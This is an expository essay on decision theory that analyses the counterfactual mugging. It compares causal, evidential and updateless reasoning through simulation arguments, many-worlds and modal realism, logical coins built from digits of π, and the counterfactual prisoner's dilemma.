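When a dependence function has jumps, the method can fail completely. Cooper and colleagues prove that for some such problems, no reasonable self-locating beliefs make CDT accept the best advance policy. Beliefs are unreasonable in this sense if they give no probability to being an exact copy that may well exist, imply that one's act in the copy's position makes no difference to what the copy does, or give some probability to a position that can't occur.

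The theorems also assume that the agent and its dependants randomise independently. Suppose an agent may pay $1 for one of two boxes, and the predictor has put $3 in whichever box its simulation of the agent did not take. If the simulation took neither, the predictor has chosen a box at random. If the agent and the simulation randomise independently, the agent can toss a coin to pick a box and expect to gain 50 cents. If they must always choose alike, any box the agent buys is empty, so its best policy is to buy neither. But a CDT agent that expects to buy neither also expects each box to hold $1.50 on average, so it wants to buy one.

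The mugging lies within these limits. Cooper and colleagues' main framework has only one observation, but an agent in the mugging might hear "tails" or see heads. They extend the method to several observations by treating each one separately and holding the agent's responses to the others fixed, and their main result carries over. In the mugging, only the response to "tails" affects any payoff. With a perfect predictor, paying with probability p has an expected value of $4,950 × p before the coin toss. This value increases with p, so CDT accepts only the policy of paying for certain.

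If the predictor makes mistakes, the agent can still assign probability ½ to being the prediction and ½ to being the original. Like Dai's agent, it then pays when paying raises by more than 0.01 the probability that the predictor predicts payment.

### A predictor that runs no copy

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov did not say how the predictor works, only that it "can compute the counterfactual truth". It might prove a theorem about the agent's program or infer the agent's choice from a few habits. If the calculation doesn't simulate anyone hearing "tails", an agent that hears "tails" seems to have no reason to think it is being simulated.

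An agent that is unsure of the method should still pay. Suppose it thinks there is a probability s that the predictor runs a copy after heads, and otherwise predicts without one. The probability of being a copy, given that it hears "tails", is s / (1 + s), and paying gains

($10,000 × s − $100) / (1 + s).

This is positive if s is above 0.01. A one-in-ten chance of a simulation makes paying worth about $818. This argument is quite strong as practical advice, because someone who met such a predictor could hardly be 99% sure that it did not use simulations. But this reason to pay disappears if we stipulate that the predictor uses none.

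Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might identify with the prediction anyway. Perhaps whether something counts as me depends only on how it behaves, and a perfect prediction behaves as I do. Generalised generalised thirding would then apply even to a predictor that works with pencil and paper. However, the method doesn't fix how likely the agent is to be the prediction. With a perfect predictor, the agent can assign probability ½ to being the prediction and credit its act there with the full $10,000. Or it can assign 9/10 and credit its act there with a ninth of that, so that the expected gain from paying is 9/10 × $1,111 − 1/10 × $100 = $990. Both sets of beliefs satisfy the definition, and paying has the higher expected value under both. If nothing in the world makes one set more accurate, they seem less like beliefs about where the agent is than a way to make CDT calculate the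 slope of the advance plan.

In another commenter's example, a copy of the agent exists, but its choice has no effect. The predictor runs no conscious simulation, but the agent has a penniless friend called Bill. Whenever the coin lands heads, Bill runs a copy of the agent and makes it seem to the copy that the predictor is asking for $100. An agent that hears "tails" therefore has a ½ chance of being Bill's copy. Bill has no influence on the predictor, so a CDT agent calculates that paying loses $50 on average, and refuses.

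An EDT agent pays because it might be Bill's copy. If it is, the coin fell heads, and its payment is strong evidence that the predictor foresaw payment and gave the original $10,000. Without Bill, the agent would have been certain of tails and kept its money. So Bill's hobby changes the decision, though it changes neither the predictor nor the payoffs. A defender of the simulation reading can accept this, since Bill does change what the agent knows about the coin. Under Dai's rule, the agent pays whether or not Bill exists, because the prediction logically depends on its answer in the same way in both cases.

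### Whether the predictor is lying

If Nesov's honest predictor runs a copy of the agent after heads, it falsely tells the copy that the coin fell tails and that nothing else in reality will change whatever the agent does. The second statement is false because the copy's answer can bring the original $10,000. An agent that believes both statements about its own position can infer that it isn't the copy, and a CDT or EDT agent will then refuse to pay.

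One could reply that the words inside a simulation are part of a calculation, and are no more a lie than an actor's lines. The simulation might also contain its own coin, which did fall tails. But on either reply, an agent that hears "tails" can no longer infer how the real coin fell.

The predictor can't fix this by adding "and you are not a simulation". To find out how the agent would respond to that sentence, it must say the same sentence to the copy, so nothing it says can tell the original that it is the original. If Nesov's agent can learn from the predictor's word that the coin fell tails, then the predictor must make its prediction in some other way.

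Demski explains more generally that an agent that suspects it is in a simulation can update on its observation and still doubt it. This doubt can lead the agent to act like an updateless one. The simulation reading therefore doesn't refute the refusal view for an agent that knows the coin fell tails. DiGiovanni's argument, for example, was about an agent for which the heads world doesn't exist, while the simulation reading is about an agent that may be in that world.

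When the predictor uses a digit of π instead of a coin, the agent has to doubt its own arithmetic to think it may be the simulation. If it has worked out for itself that the digit is even, it can be a copy in a world where the digit is odd only if the predictor has tampered with its calculation. Demski notes that *logical induction*, the best-known formal model of how an agent can learn mathematics by reasoning, gives the agent no natural way to suspect this. An agent that can't suspect tampering has no reason to pay on the grounds that it may be a simulation.

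### A copy that cares only for itself

Even an agent that is probably a copy needs a reason to want the original to have the money. The predictor gives the $10,000 to the original and may switch off the copy as soon as the copy answers. An agent that cares only about this instance of itself gains nothing by paying if it is the copy and loses $100 if it is the original. In the version where the predictor runs one copy after heads, such an agent loses $50 on average by paying.

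The agent can care less about the original than about itself and still have reason to pay. If it values a dollar for the original at w times a dollar of its own, it should pay when w × $10,000 is more than $100, so again any w above 0.01 is enough. Many people would probably care that much, at least about someone who shares all their memories up to a few minutes ago. One forum commenter argued that "what is best for me" should mean what is best for anyone with the speaker's identity, which would include both the simulation and the original. Another replied that continuity matters, and that they would not want someone to throw them into the sun and then run a perfect simulation of them.

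Like the branch-influence reading, this view requires the agent to care about someone else's $10,000, but here the requirement is easier to meet. If the agent is the copy, the original is a real person in the same world who will actually receive the money.

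## Whether the other branches exist, and whether that matters

An agent that is sure it isn't a copy knows that nobody in its own branch will get the $10,000, but somebody elsewhere may, depending on what the predictor used as a coin.

### Coins that land both ways

In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, every result the theory allows for an event such as the decay of an atom occurs, each in its own branch. If the predictor's coin depends on such an event, then somebody with the agent's name and memories also exists who saw heads. That person now has $10,000 or nothing, depending on what the predictor foresaw.

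Paying is then much like giving a present to a real counterpart. The branches no longer affect each other, so the agent's $100 doesn't cause the prize, and a CDT agent still refuses. But an EDT agent that wants its counterpart to have the prize will pay, because its payment is strong evidence that the counterpart has it. DiGiovanni's reason for refusing was that the heads world doesn't exist. An EDT agent that believes in many worlds can't give that reason. To refuse, it would have to say that it doesn't care about the person who saw heads.

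People who accept many worlds already need some way to weigh one future self against another. *Three kinds of branching universe* (Wallace 2005), an unpublished paper whose claims Wallace may no longer endorse, describes an agent that is about to split in two. It can bet $1,000 that a particle will decay or that it won't. The payout process then erases every trace of the bet and of what the particle did, so both bets lead to the same universe, in which one successor has $1,000 and the other has nothing. An agent that cares only about having the money afterwards has no reason to prefer either bet, so it must give its two successors equal weight.

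In *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* (2004), the philosopher Hilary Greaves interprets such probability weights as measures of how much an agent cares about each of its future branches. She argues that an agent that knows every result will occur has nothing to be uncertain about, but should care about all of those branches.

Wallace and Greaves were both writing about branches in an agent's future. The agent that saw tails and the one that saw heads are more like siblings, since both descend from the agent that existed before the coin toss. A reason to provide for one's successors doesn't automatically extend to siblings.

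The postscript to Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* excludes the quantum version by supposing that the coin falls the same way in nearly all quantum branches. Let ε be the share of branches in which it lands heads, and suppose the agent cares equally about every branch. Paying gains ε × $10,000 and costs (1 − ε) × $100, so it is worthwhile if ε is above 1/101. The postscript's condition removes the argument from real counterparts only if the coin lands tails in more than about 99% of branches.

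### Coins that land one way

If the coin is deterministic, the earlier state of the world settles the result, so a coin that lands tails was never going to land heads. The prior probability of ½ describes what the agent didn't know, not two groups of people, one richer than the other.

The calculation might describe two real groups of agents if the universe is large enough. Somewhere far away, a near-duplicate of the agent may be facing a near-duplicate of the predictor. An exact duplicate in exactly the same surroundings would also see tails, but a slightly different flick of the thumb would produce heads. Suppose that many such agents face the bargain, that half of them see heads, and that they all decide in the same way. They gain an average of $4,950 each if they pay rather than refuse. That figure, which seemed only to reflect the agent's earlier ignorance, is now the average gain in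 a real population. This makes the mugging much more like Carlsmith's case of the distant twin, and it is open to the same doubt about twins who are not quite alike.

A commenter under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too*, a 2012 forum post, made this argument about an agent that wants only paperclips. A powerful being offers the agent a choice between 10¹⁰ paperclips and 10²⁰ staples for another agent, which wants only staples. The first agent has no reason to choose staples if it considers the offer alone. But if the universe contains many such offers, the staple agent gets to choose in about half of them, and both agents get far more of what they want if each chooses the larger number for the other. The commenter said they were confused about what the agent should do if there is only one offer. Nesov presents his bargain as unique, although an agent in a large universe could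 hardly be certain of that.

### Coins that could not have landed otherwise

Nesov replaced the coin with a mathematical fact in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009). The predictor reports that the 10,000th decimal digit of π is 8, and asks the agent for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, the predictor would have given the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid on finding it even. The digit is a *logical coin*, and it is even in every branch of any universe.

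Suppose the digit is odd and the predictor must decide whether to hand over the prize. It needs to know what the agent would do if the digit were even. But an agent that checked the digit would find that it is odd, so it is unclear what "if you had checked and found it even" means, and therefore what the predictor has to work out.

Nesov answers that the predictor edits the agent's program, replacing the part that calculates whether the digit is even with the answer "even". The result is an ordinary program that contains no contradiction. The edit also stops an agent from winning the prize with a rule of paying only if the digit is odd. Such an agent never pays when actually asked, but a predictor that ran its program unedited would see it pay. The edited program does not pay, so the agent gets no prize.

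One reader objected that there is no objective answer to what an agent would do if the digit were even, because it depends on how someone wrote the predictor. If Nesov's method works for a digit of π, it should also work for the number 1, but it is hard to say what an agent would do if 1 were even. Nesov thought the two cases differed in degree. An agent's knowledge of a remote digit sits in one place in its program, while its knowledge that 1 is odd affects nearly everything it thinks.

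Commenters suggested two other methods. The predictor could look for proofs of "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses". When the digit is odd, both are provable because the "if" part is false, so the predictor would go by the shorter proof. But if there is a very short proof that the digit is odd, the two proofs may be about the same length, and an agent could lose the prize through no fault of its own. The predictor could instead tell the agent that the digit is even and see what it does. This makes the prediction well defined, because the predictor only has to run the agent on a certain input, but it doesn't make an odd digit any more possible.

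The agent should also ask who chose the digit. Nobody knows how a fair coin will land, but a predictor can look up digits of π and offer the bargain only when it will collect. One commenter suggested having the predictor toss an ordinary coin to decide whether an even or an odd digit will cost the agent money. This makes the bargain fair, but the uncertainty then comes from the coin, as in the original mugging. In a discussion under *Two Types of Updatelessness*, a participant imagined a predictor that asks for $1 and says it would have given $100 if the second prime number had been 4. The participant eventually decided that the agent probably shouldn't pay. The agent also shouldn't pay a predictor that searches for complicated false statements, even if the agent can't tell that they are false.

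### A proof that the agent pays

A commenter in the same discussion made the logical version precise enough to analyse. The agent can find only short proofs. The predictor can find proofs of medium length, which is enough to trace everything the agent does. Finding out whether the digit is even takes a long proof. The payoffs are as follows:

- If the digit is even and the agent pays, it loses $100.
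- If the digit is odd, and there is a medium-length proof that the agent pays if the digit is even, it gains $10,000.
- Otherwise it gains and loses nothing.

For each act, the agent looks for short proofs of what it would get if the digit were even and what it would get if the digit were odd. It adds the two amounts, then performs the act with the highest total it has proved.

The agent can easily calculate its total if it pays. The predictor can prove that it pays by tracing its program, so the total is $10,000 − $100 = $9,900. Refusing could beat this only if the agent proved that a refuser also gets the $10,000. According to the commenter, that would require a medium-length proof that the agent pays if the digit is even. But if the agent refuses, there is also a medium-length proof that it refuses. Together, the two would prove that the digit is odd. By assumption, no proof of that length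 can do this, so the agent pays.

The commenter went on to explain why this isn't a victory for the updateless answer, although it looks like one. The agent never finds out that refusing is worth nothing, because to prove that, it would have to rule out a medium-length proof that the digit is odd. If such a proof existed, "if the digit is even, the agent pays" would be provable for every agent, and the predictor would reward refusers too. We know that no such proof exists because we set up the problem. The agent can't know this, because it would first have to show that its rules of proof lead to no contradiction within medium-length proofs, and it can't do that with short proofs.

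So the agent pays because it has found a total for paying and none for refusing, not because it has compared $9,900 with $0. It would also pay if the prize were only $50, since it would then have a total of −$50 for paying and still none for refusing. Because the agent would accept a losing bargain for the same reason as a good one, its choice to pay is no evidence that accepting the good one is rational.

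Demski replied that an agent doesn't need to *prove* that a digit is hard to calculate. It could guess this from experience, and allow some probability that the predictor can calculate it. The commenter agreed that this might help. The agent could think briefly, choose a policy while it still doesn't know the digit, and then stick to that policy. Somebody would still have to decide how long the agent should think, which depends on how much knowledge a prior should leave out.

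Even if all this worked, the agent would be paying for the sake of a world that cannot exist. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* compares this to being asked to pay because 2 + 2 = 4, to help copies of oneself in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5. The post calls this conclusion startling, but hard to avoid for an agent that accepts bets on digits of π and wants its later choices to agree with its earlier plans. One commenter objected that people can care about mathematical structures, but not about the statements that describe them. On this view, a false statement about π describes no structure, so it gives an agent nothing to care about.

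Another forum commenter thought that people do care about such cases. Most people would pay a penny now to prevent their family from dying if some remote digit of π is even, and another penny to prevent it if the digit is odd, although they know that one of these is impossible. This is true, but they would stop paying for the impossible one once they learned which it was. The example therefore supports paying before the agent calculates the digit, but not after.

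### Worlds that exist and don't count

The philosopher David Lewis defended *modal realism*, the view that our entire cosmos is one of a vast number of worlds isolated from each other in space, time and causation (Bricker, 2014, *Lewis's On the Plurality of Worlds*). Whatever might have happened here does happen in one of them. If modal realism is true, some world contains a counterpart of the agent who sees heads, even when the coin in our world is deterministic. No world contains an odd 10,000th digit, because Lewis's worlds cover only what is possible.

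Modal realism raises the question of whether its believers should care about other worlds, or stop caring about this one. In 1974, Robert Adams asked what a modal realist could find wrong with bringing about evils, given that they will happen in some other world if they don't happen in this one. Lewis replied in section 2.6 of *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986). Cresswell's *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can* (2005) quotes Lewis's point that it is futile to want the whole system of worlds to be different, since it could not have been. People's desires are usually about themselves. For example, someone who buys a lottery ticket knows that somebody will win, and wants to be the winner.

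Lewis thought that moral aims are "egocentric" as well. Nolan (2021) explains in *What Would Lewis Do?* that Lewis used the word broadly, to include concern for one's family, country or planet. Lewis wrote that evils in other worlds "should not seem even momentarily relevant" to people who think of morality in terms of loyalty, honour or duty. He admitted that his view would be a problem for a very pure utilitarian, who wants the greatest total good wherever it occurs, because the total across all worlds is the same whatever anyone does.

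So Lewis, the philosopher best known for believing in other worlds, thought their existence gave us no reason to act for their sake. He also defended causal decision theory, which would have led him to keep the $100 anyway. A commenter under *SUDT*, a post that sets out a simplified updateless theory, had the opposite reaction, that if other worlds are real, caring only about our own looks parochial. Lewis would have agreed that his view was parochial but wouldn't have considered that a flaw.

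Logical dependence doesn't give a pure utilitarian a reason to pay. All correctly working copies of the agent's program give the same answer to "tails" in every world. If they pay, their counterparts in worlds where the coin landed heads are rich. But Lewis's worlds also contain agents with slightly different programs, who refuse and whose counterparts get nothing. The agent's answer determines which group its own copies belong to, but doesn't change the total utility across all worlds. To have a reason to pay, the agent must care especially about agents like itself or give some worlds more weight than others.

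Cresswell's own, more radical answer to Adams is that, for a modal realist, saying that something happens in another world only means that it is possible. Suppose I walk past a drowning child, telling myself, "If I don't save her, my counterpart will." This means only that I could have saved her, which is why I am to blame.

Cresswell contrasts this with Mark Heller's example of Roz, who can save a drowning child on Earth, and Lisa, who can save another on a distant planet. A physical link between their brains ensures that exactly one of them will choose to save the child near her. Heller doubts that it is clear Roz has a duty to save her child, since if she doesn't, Lisa will save the other. Cresswell largely agrees, but says that Roz and Lisa both belong to the actual universe, while counterparts in Lewis's worlds do not.

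The same distinction applies to the mugging. Quantum branches and distant near-duplicates, if there are any, are parts of what actually exists, and an agent may have reason to help the people in them. But if Cresswell is right, "someone wins $10,000 in another possible world" only means that the agent could have won $10,000. The refuser already accepts that, so modal realism adds no new argument for paying.

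### Everything that mathematics allows

*Towards a New Decision Theory* proposed an even larger collection, every mathematical structure, as the default for a general decision theory. An agent would then have preferences about all of mathematics and try to improve whatever parts depend on its decisions. One reason was that nobody can rule out the physicist Max Tegmark's suggestion that every mathematical structure also exists physically. The other was that people might care about mathematical structures directly, in which case their physical existence wouldn't matter.

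One forum reader answered that they did not care what happened in any structure except the world they were in. For such a person, ignoring the other structures is equivalent to updating. Someone replied that a person who expects to face muggings would want their future self to care. Like the argument for committing in advance, this reply gives someone who has already seen tails and doesn't care about the other structures no reason to pay.

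The reader was not entirely comfortable with this position. If there are many worlds, the people in each of them think theirs is the real one, and an agent cannot work out exactly which one it is in from any finite amount of evidence. "I care only about the actual world" is then an ethical principle that favours one set of people over others, rather than an observation about what exists.

### The prior as a measure of concern

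Later in 2009, Dai went further and reinterpreted the prior itself. *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* compares four accounts of the weights that an agent gives to possible worlds:

- One world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is.
- All the worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one the agent is in.
- Some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each one is.
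- All the worlds are real, and the weights measure how much the agent cares about each.

Dai objected that the weights in the first three accounts seem arbitrary, because an agent that hasn't yet observed anything has no information about which world is real, or how real each one is. The weights in the fourth account are arbitrary too, but they express the agent's values, which are allowed to be arbitrary, so Dai leaned towards that account.

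If the weight measures concern, an updateless agent that has seen tails can still give heads a weight of ½ without ignoring the evidence. It can be certain that the coin landed tails and care as much about what happens after heads as about what happens after tails.

Garrabrant holds a similar view in *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs*. On this view, saying that a coin has a 90% chance of landing heads means caring nine times as much about the futures where it lands heads as about those where it lands tails. This seems to imply that people with different probabilities just have different values, and that none of them can be wrong, but Garrabrant denies that this has to follow.

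In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, David Matolcsi imagines someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is in the next room. Matolcsi wants to say that this person is mistaken, not just expressing a taste. A common suggestion is to give more weight to simpler worlds, meaning those that a shorter computer program can describe. But the program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which describing Bigfoot's presence next door takes hardly any code. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, Matolcsi rejects weighting by simplicity as an account of how much to care about different worlds. Someone who carries an umbrella helps the versions of themselves who get rained on and burdens the others, and Matolcsi thinks that which of them to help more is a personal value judgement.

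A commenter under Dai's post asked why, in that case, people shouldn't adopt a "wishful thinking" prior and care only about worlds in which everything goes well. Another participant answered that people don't care in this way. If someone proved to you that all possible worlds were real, you would probably not put your savings into lottery tickets to benefit the versions of you who win. This seems true of what people care about, but it doesn't show that they would be mistaken to care about something else.

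If the weights are values, an updateless agent who pays after seeing tails isn't denying the facts. But the same reasoning defends someone who refuses to pay. If she cared about heads before the toss and stopped caring after seeing tails, her values changed with the evidence. A payer may find that unattractive, but can't call it a false belief.

Arguing from the refuser's side, Leong asked why anyone should care about something that isn't real. Even if unrealised branches were real, Leong added, we could imagine an agent that didn't care about its counterparts in them, just as we can imagine one that likes being hit on the head with a hammer. The same gap affects the branch-influence reading, since an agent could determine what happens in a branch without caring about it. A branch's existence therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for concern, because Lewis shows that one can believe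 in other worlds without caring about them, and Dai's fourth account could be adapted to let an agent care about worlds it doesn't believe in.

*SUDT* accepts that a decision theory can't tell agents what to value, so an agent that doesn't care about unrealised branches should refuse. But it gives two reasons not to treat updating as mere indifference. One comes from an introspective test, in which the author imagined being a person who doesn't exist but whose choices somehow influence the real world, and found that they would still care what happened there.

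The other reason indifference can't be what updating means in general is that it sometimes needs a number that ordinary updating doesn't provide. Suppose an indifferent agent gives the same value, c, to everything that happens in branches it isn't in. In the mugging, c is the same whether the agent pays or refuses, so it doesn't affect the choice, and indifference reproduces updating. But if one of the agent's options would mean that it never exists, the agent must compare c with the value of a world it lives in, so its choice depends on how large c is.

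### Caring a little

An agent can care about unrealised branches to a limited degree. Dai once suggested in a comment that an agent might care less about worlds in which it doesn't exist as a conscious observer, without being completely indifferent to them. Suppose that, after seeing tails, an agent values a dollar in the heads branch w times as much as a dollar in the tails branch. With a perfect predictor, the agent should pay if w is greater than $100 divided by the prize.

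| Prize after heads | The agent pays if w is above |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.01 |
| $1,000 | 0.10 |
| $200 | 0.50 |
| $101 | 0.99 |

Dai used the $101 prize to separate full concern from partial concern. A fully updateless agent accepts even this bargain, which was worth 50 cents before the toss. An agent that cares half as much about the other branch refuses it, but pays when the prize is $10,000. Nesov's original figures may persuade so many people because they make paying the right choice for almost anyone who cares about the heads branch at all.

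Doubt about whether a counterpart exists can have the same effect as weak concern for it. Suppose the coin is quantum, and an EDT agent thinks there is a 5% chance that many worlds is true. If it would care about a real counterpart as much as about itself, and not at all about an imaginary one, its w is 0.05. Paying is then worth 0.05 × $10,000 − $100 = $400. If the prize were only $101, the agent would have to be more than 99% sure that its counterpart existed for paying to be worthwhile.

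Even a small w has drastic consequences if the stakes are high enough. *SUDT* describes a version of the mugging in which the coin had a 0.001 probability of landing tails and has done so (heads and tails are swapped here to match Nesov's coin). The agent can now choose between an excellent future for humanity and humanity's destruction. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have brought about the opposite of whatever it foresaw the agent choosing after tails. A policy of choosing destruction saves humanity with a probability of 0.999, so the updateless agent destroys the only humanity there is. An agent with partial concern does the same if 0.999 × w is more than 0.001, so the borderline is a w of almost exactly one thousandth. Many people who would hand over $100 will not accept this, and the arithmetic doesn't easily explain the difference.

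Partial concern also leaves the agent dynamically inconsistent. Suppose the agent gives both branches equal weight before the toss, but w is ½ afterward. Before the toss, it would commit to paying $100 after tails for a $150 prize after heads, because that plan is worth ½ × $150 − ½ × $100 = $25. After tails, it values paying at ½ × $150 − $100 = −$25, so it refuses.

Dai suggested that a person's values might instead have two parts, one that concerns other people and ignores observations, and another that concerns oneself and changes with observations. Such an agent would not pay $100 if the $10,000 after heads would have made its counterpart rich, but it would pay if the money would have gone to treating sick strangers. This fits the common feeling that morality is more impartial than self-interest, but oddly, it means the agent cares about strangers who don't exist and not about the version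 of itself that doesn't exist.

In the discussion under *SUDT*, Dai connected the problem to copying. Each copy of an updateless agent cares equally about both copies, while each copy of a typical selfish human cares more about itself. Dai thought this sort of selfishness was closely related to the intuition against paying, and was no longer sure updateless decision theory gives the right answer to the counterfactual mugging. Nobody had yet worked out whether selfishness is a mistake or, if it isn't, how to build it into an updateless agent.

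## Whether ignoring other branches leaves an agent worse off

Ignoring other branches would be a mistake by the agent's own standards if it left the agent worse off in its own branch. In the mugging it doesn't, because an agent that refuses to pay after tails keeps the $100 that a payer hands over. Defenders of the updateless rule have therefore looked for cases in which ignoring other branches leaves an agent poorer in its own branch.

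### Who gets the gain

Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* sorts cases by who benefits from updateless reasoning. In an *all-upside* case, the agent is better off in the situation where it decides. In a *mixed-upside* case, the agent is worse off there, and the gain goes to another possible self that the agent no longer believes in. LessWrong's wiki entry on the mugging classifies it as mixed-upside, unlike Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker.

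Demski's all-upside example is a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out the prediction before choosing. An agent that then treats the prediction as a known fact will take both boxes. The predictor can foresee this from a general understanding of how the agent reasons, so it leaves the opaque box empty. An agent that sticks to the choice it would have made before doing the calculation takes one box and gets $1,000,000 instead of $1,000.

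One commenter doubted that the gain in such cases goes to the same agent. Someone who has calculated that the box is empty, and still takes only that box, doesn't fill it. Their choice means that their own situation could not have arisen, and a luckier self gets the million. In the mugging, by contrast, the agent that saw tails exists whatever it does. Demski accepted this and restated the distinction, saying that an all-upside policy replaces some possible situations with better ones, while a mixed-upside policy is a gamble.

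The expected value of paying in the mugging depends on the prior probability of heads, h. It is h × $10,000 − (1 − h) × $100, which is positive only if h is above 1/101. Taking one box in the Newcomb variant is better by $999,000 whatever the prior. Demski therefore calls the claim that payers do better in the mugging "quite subjective". He also notes that a decision theory can handle the all-upside cases without paying the mugger, as at least one existing proposal did. Success in all-upside cases therefore supports paying only if something connects the two kinds of case.

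### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

Leong and the forum poster cousin_it independently came up with a case that might show that ignoring other branches leaves an agent worse off. A perfect predictor tosses a coin, tells the agent how it landed, and asks for $100 either way. It then pays the agent $10,000 if the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. The agent has four possible policies.

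| Policy | Result after heads | Result after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after both | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay after heads only | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay after tails only | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse after both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Refusing now saves the agent $100, whatever it would have done on the other result. But an agent that reasons this way after heads will reason the same way after tails, so it gets nothing. An agent that always pays is certain to get $9,900, even if the coin is heavily biased. Leong later preferred a version in which the predictor asks for $1 and does $1 million of damage to anyone who would have refused on the other result.

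The case combines two muggings. If we hold fixed what the agent does after heads, paying after tails costs $100 in the tails branch and brings $10,000 in the heads branch, as in Nesov's story. The same is true with heads and tails exchanged. Each bargain has an expected value of $4,950 before the toss, and an agent that turns down both gives up a certain $9,900.

Cousin_it could not think of an opposite case, in which an agent that cares only about its own branch is certain to get more. The general reason is that a policy that beats another in every branch also has the higher average under any prior, so an agent that picks the policy with the highest average never picks the worse one. This reasoning requires that the agent's prior cover the situation and that the payoffs depend only on its policy.

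### Paying for one's own sake

The commenter who had objected to Leong's Principle F, arguing that some known facts depend on the agent's decision, thought the new case had no bearing on the mugging. In the new case, the agent's payment is linked to what it would have done on the other result, and that link earns it $10,000 in the real world. It therefore has a reason to pay even if it doesn't care about its other self. In the mugging, the only reason to pay is to help that other self, so an agent can consistently pay in the new case and refuse in the mugging.

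In evidential terms, the argument depends on r, the amount by which paying now raises the probability that the agent would have paid on the other result. An EDT agent that has seen tails expects to gain r × $10,000 − $100 by paying, so it pays if r is above 0.01. It has updated on the coin in the ordinary way and considers only money it may actually receive. The conclusion in LessWrong's entry that an updateful agent gets nothing is therefore true of a CDT agent, which treats the prediction as fixed, but not of an EDT agent that expects to behave the same way after heads and tails.

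Leong granted that paying here doesn't commit anyone to paying the mugger, but thought the case still refuted the principle of considering only the branches that fit what one knows. The commenter replied that this principle could mean two things. If it forbids an agent from considering predictions about what it would have done elsewhere, the case does refute it, but so does Newcomb's problem. If it only forbids acting to benefit another self, the case doesn't refute it.

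Leong then suggested that an agent comparing its options should ignore what it knows about how it decides, and treat its responses to heads and to tails as independent. Otherwise, an agent that knew it maximised utility might find that it had only one option to consider. The commenter replied with the example of twins in a prisoner's dilemma, one in a green room and the other in a blue one. Nobody would expect the colour to make one twin cooperate and the other betray, and the commenter argued that how the coin lands is just as irrelevant to the decision.

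Leong eventually agreed with the commenter, but proposed a fix in which the predictor asks for $100 after heads and $200 after tails. An agent that decides consistently might still pay $100 but refuse to pay $200, so paying after heads no longer guarantees that it would have paid after tails. Leong suspected that the agent would then have to compare whole policies.

With those figures, the repair makes little difference. After tails, the EDT agent needs r above 0.02 instead of 0.01, and most agents that would pay $200 for this reason would also pay $100. The change matters more to someone who relies on strict logical dependence. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* (2022) considers two agents that use slightly different approximations of the same decision theory. If one agent imagines changing the output of its own calculation, the other's output stays the same, though the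 two remain correlated. An agent that relies on correlation can still cooperate.

A larger difference in price does hurt the EDT agent. Suppose the predictor asks for $9,000 after tails. Paying after both results still guarantees a profit of $9,900 after heads and $1,000 after tails. But if the agent thinks that paying $9,000 raises the probability that it would have paid $100 by only 0.5, it expects to lose $4,000 by paying, so it refuses. If it foresees this refusal when the coin lands heads, it has no reason to pay the $100 either. It then gets nothing in either branch, although paying in both would have earned it at least $1,000 in each.

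An agent that judges each act only by its results in its own branch can lose money it wanted in that branch. This part of Leong's argument holds. It gives an agent that refuses to pay in the mugging a reason to follow a policy that is better in every branch, but the mugging offers no such policy. Leong thought that considering other branches only when such a policy exists would be an unprincipled exception.

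One can test that complaint by reducing the prize after tails from $10,000 to Z, with both prices back at $100. Always paying then leaves the agent with $9,900 after heads and Z − $100 after tails. When Z is $0, this is in effect the original mugging, since paying after tails brings the agent nothing in that branch. A refuser who makes the exception pays when Z is $101 but not when Z is $99, although in both cases $9,900 in the heads branch depends on the choice. This cutoff looks arbitrary to someone who counts both branches, but to the refuser it is where paying changes from a profit to a loss.

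A commenter under Leong's post proposed an intermediate view, in which the agent gives full weight to what lies ahead and a shrinking weight to branches it has left behind. The branch that split off at the most recent chance event gets weight r, the one before it r², and so on, where r is now a fixed fraction. If r is one half, the agent pays the mugger as long as the toss is among the last six chance events. The heads branch has a weight of 1/64 at six events, so the prize counts for about $156, and this falls to $78 at seven. The proposal is coherent, but the commenter offered no argument for it, and it is hard to see why a few unrelated coin tosses should release an agent from paying.

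### The same dilemma with a digit of π

Leong extended the case to mathematical facts in *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty* (2020). The predictor tells the agent whether a remote digit of π is even or odd, asks for $100 either way, and rewards the agent if it would have paid on being told the opposite. The digit has the same parity in every possible world, but the predictor only needs to know how the agent would respond if told otherwise. An agent that always pays nets $9,900.

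Leong hoped that anyone who paid here would also pay in the mathematical version of the mugging. Demski made two objections in a comment. The first is that EDT also gets the $9,900 if the agent thinks its two responses are correlated closely enough. The second is that someone who pays here but not in the mugging will explain that this policy is guaranteed to be better "even in this branch", so they haven't been persuaded to consider any other branch. If anything, the mathematical version strengthens the objection, because the agent has a good reason to pay without caring about an impossible world.

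### Hiding a low card

In the card game in *Embedded Agency*, Alice can hide her card, and she loses p² dollars if Bob gives it a probability p of being high. Demski thought this game would meet with fewer objections than the original mugging. Garrabrant, who devised the game, thought the original mugging feels like a trick, whereas in the card game Alice sets up the dilemma herself by wanting to keep a secret.

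Bob's honesty comes from his own payoffs. He loses p² if the card is low and (1 − p)² if it is high, so he does best by stating what he really believes. Suppose Alice shows a low card with probability s and never shows a high one. When she shows nothing, Bob's probability that the card is high is 1/(2 − s), and her average loss works out to

1 / (2 × (2 − s)) dollars.

This is 25 cents if she never shows a card and rises steadily to 50 cents if she always shows a low one.

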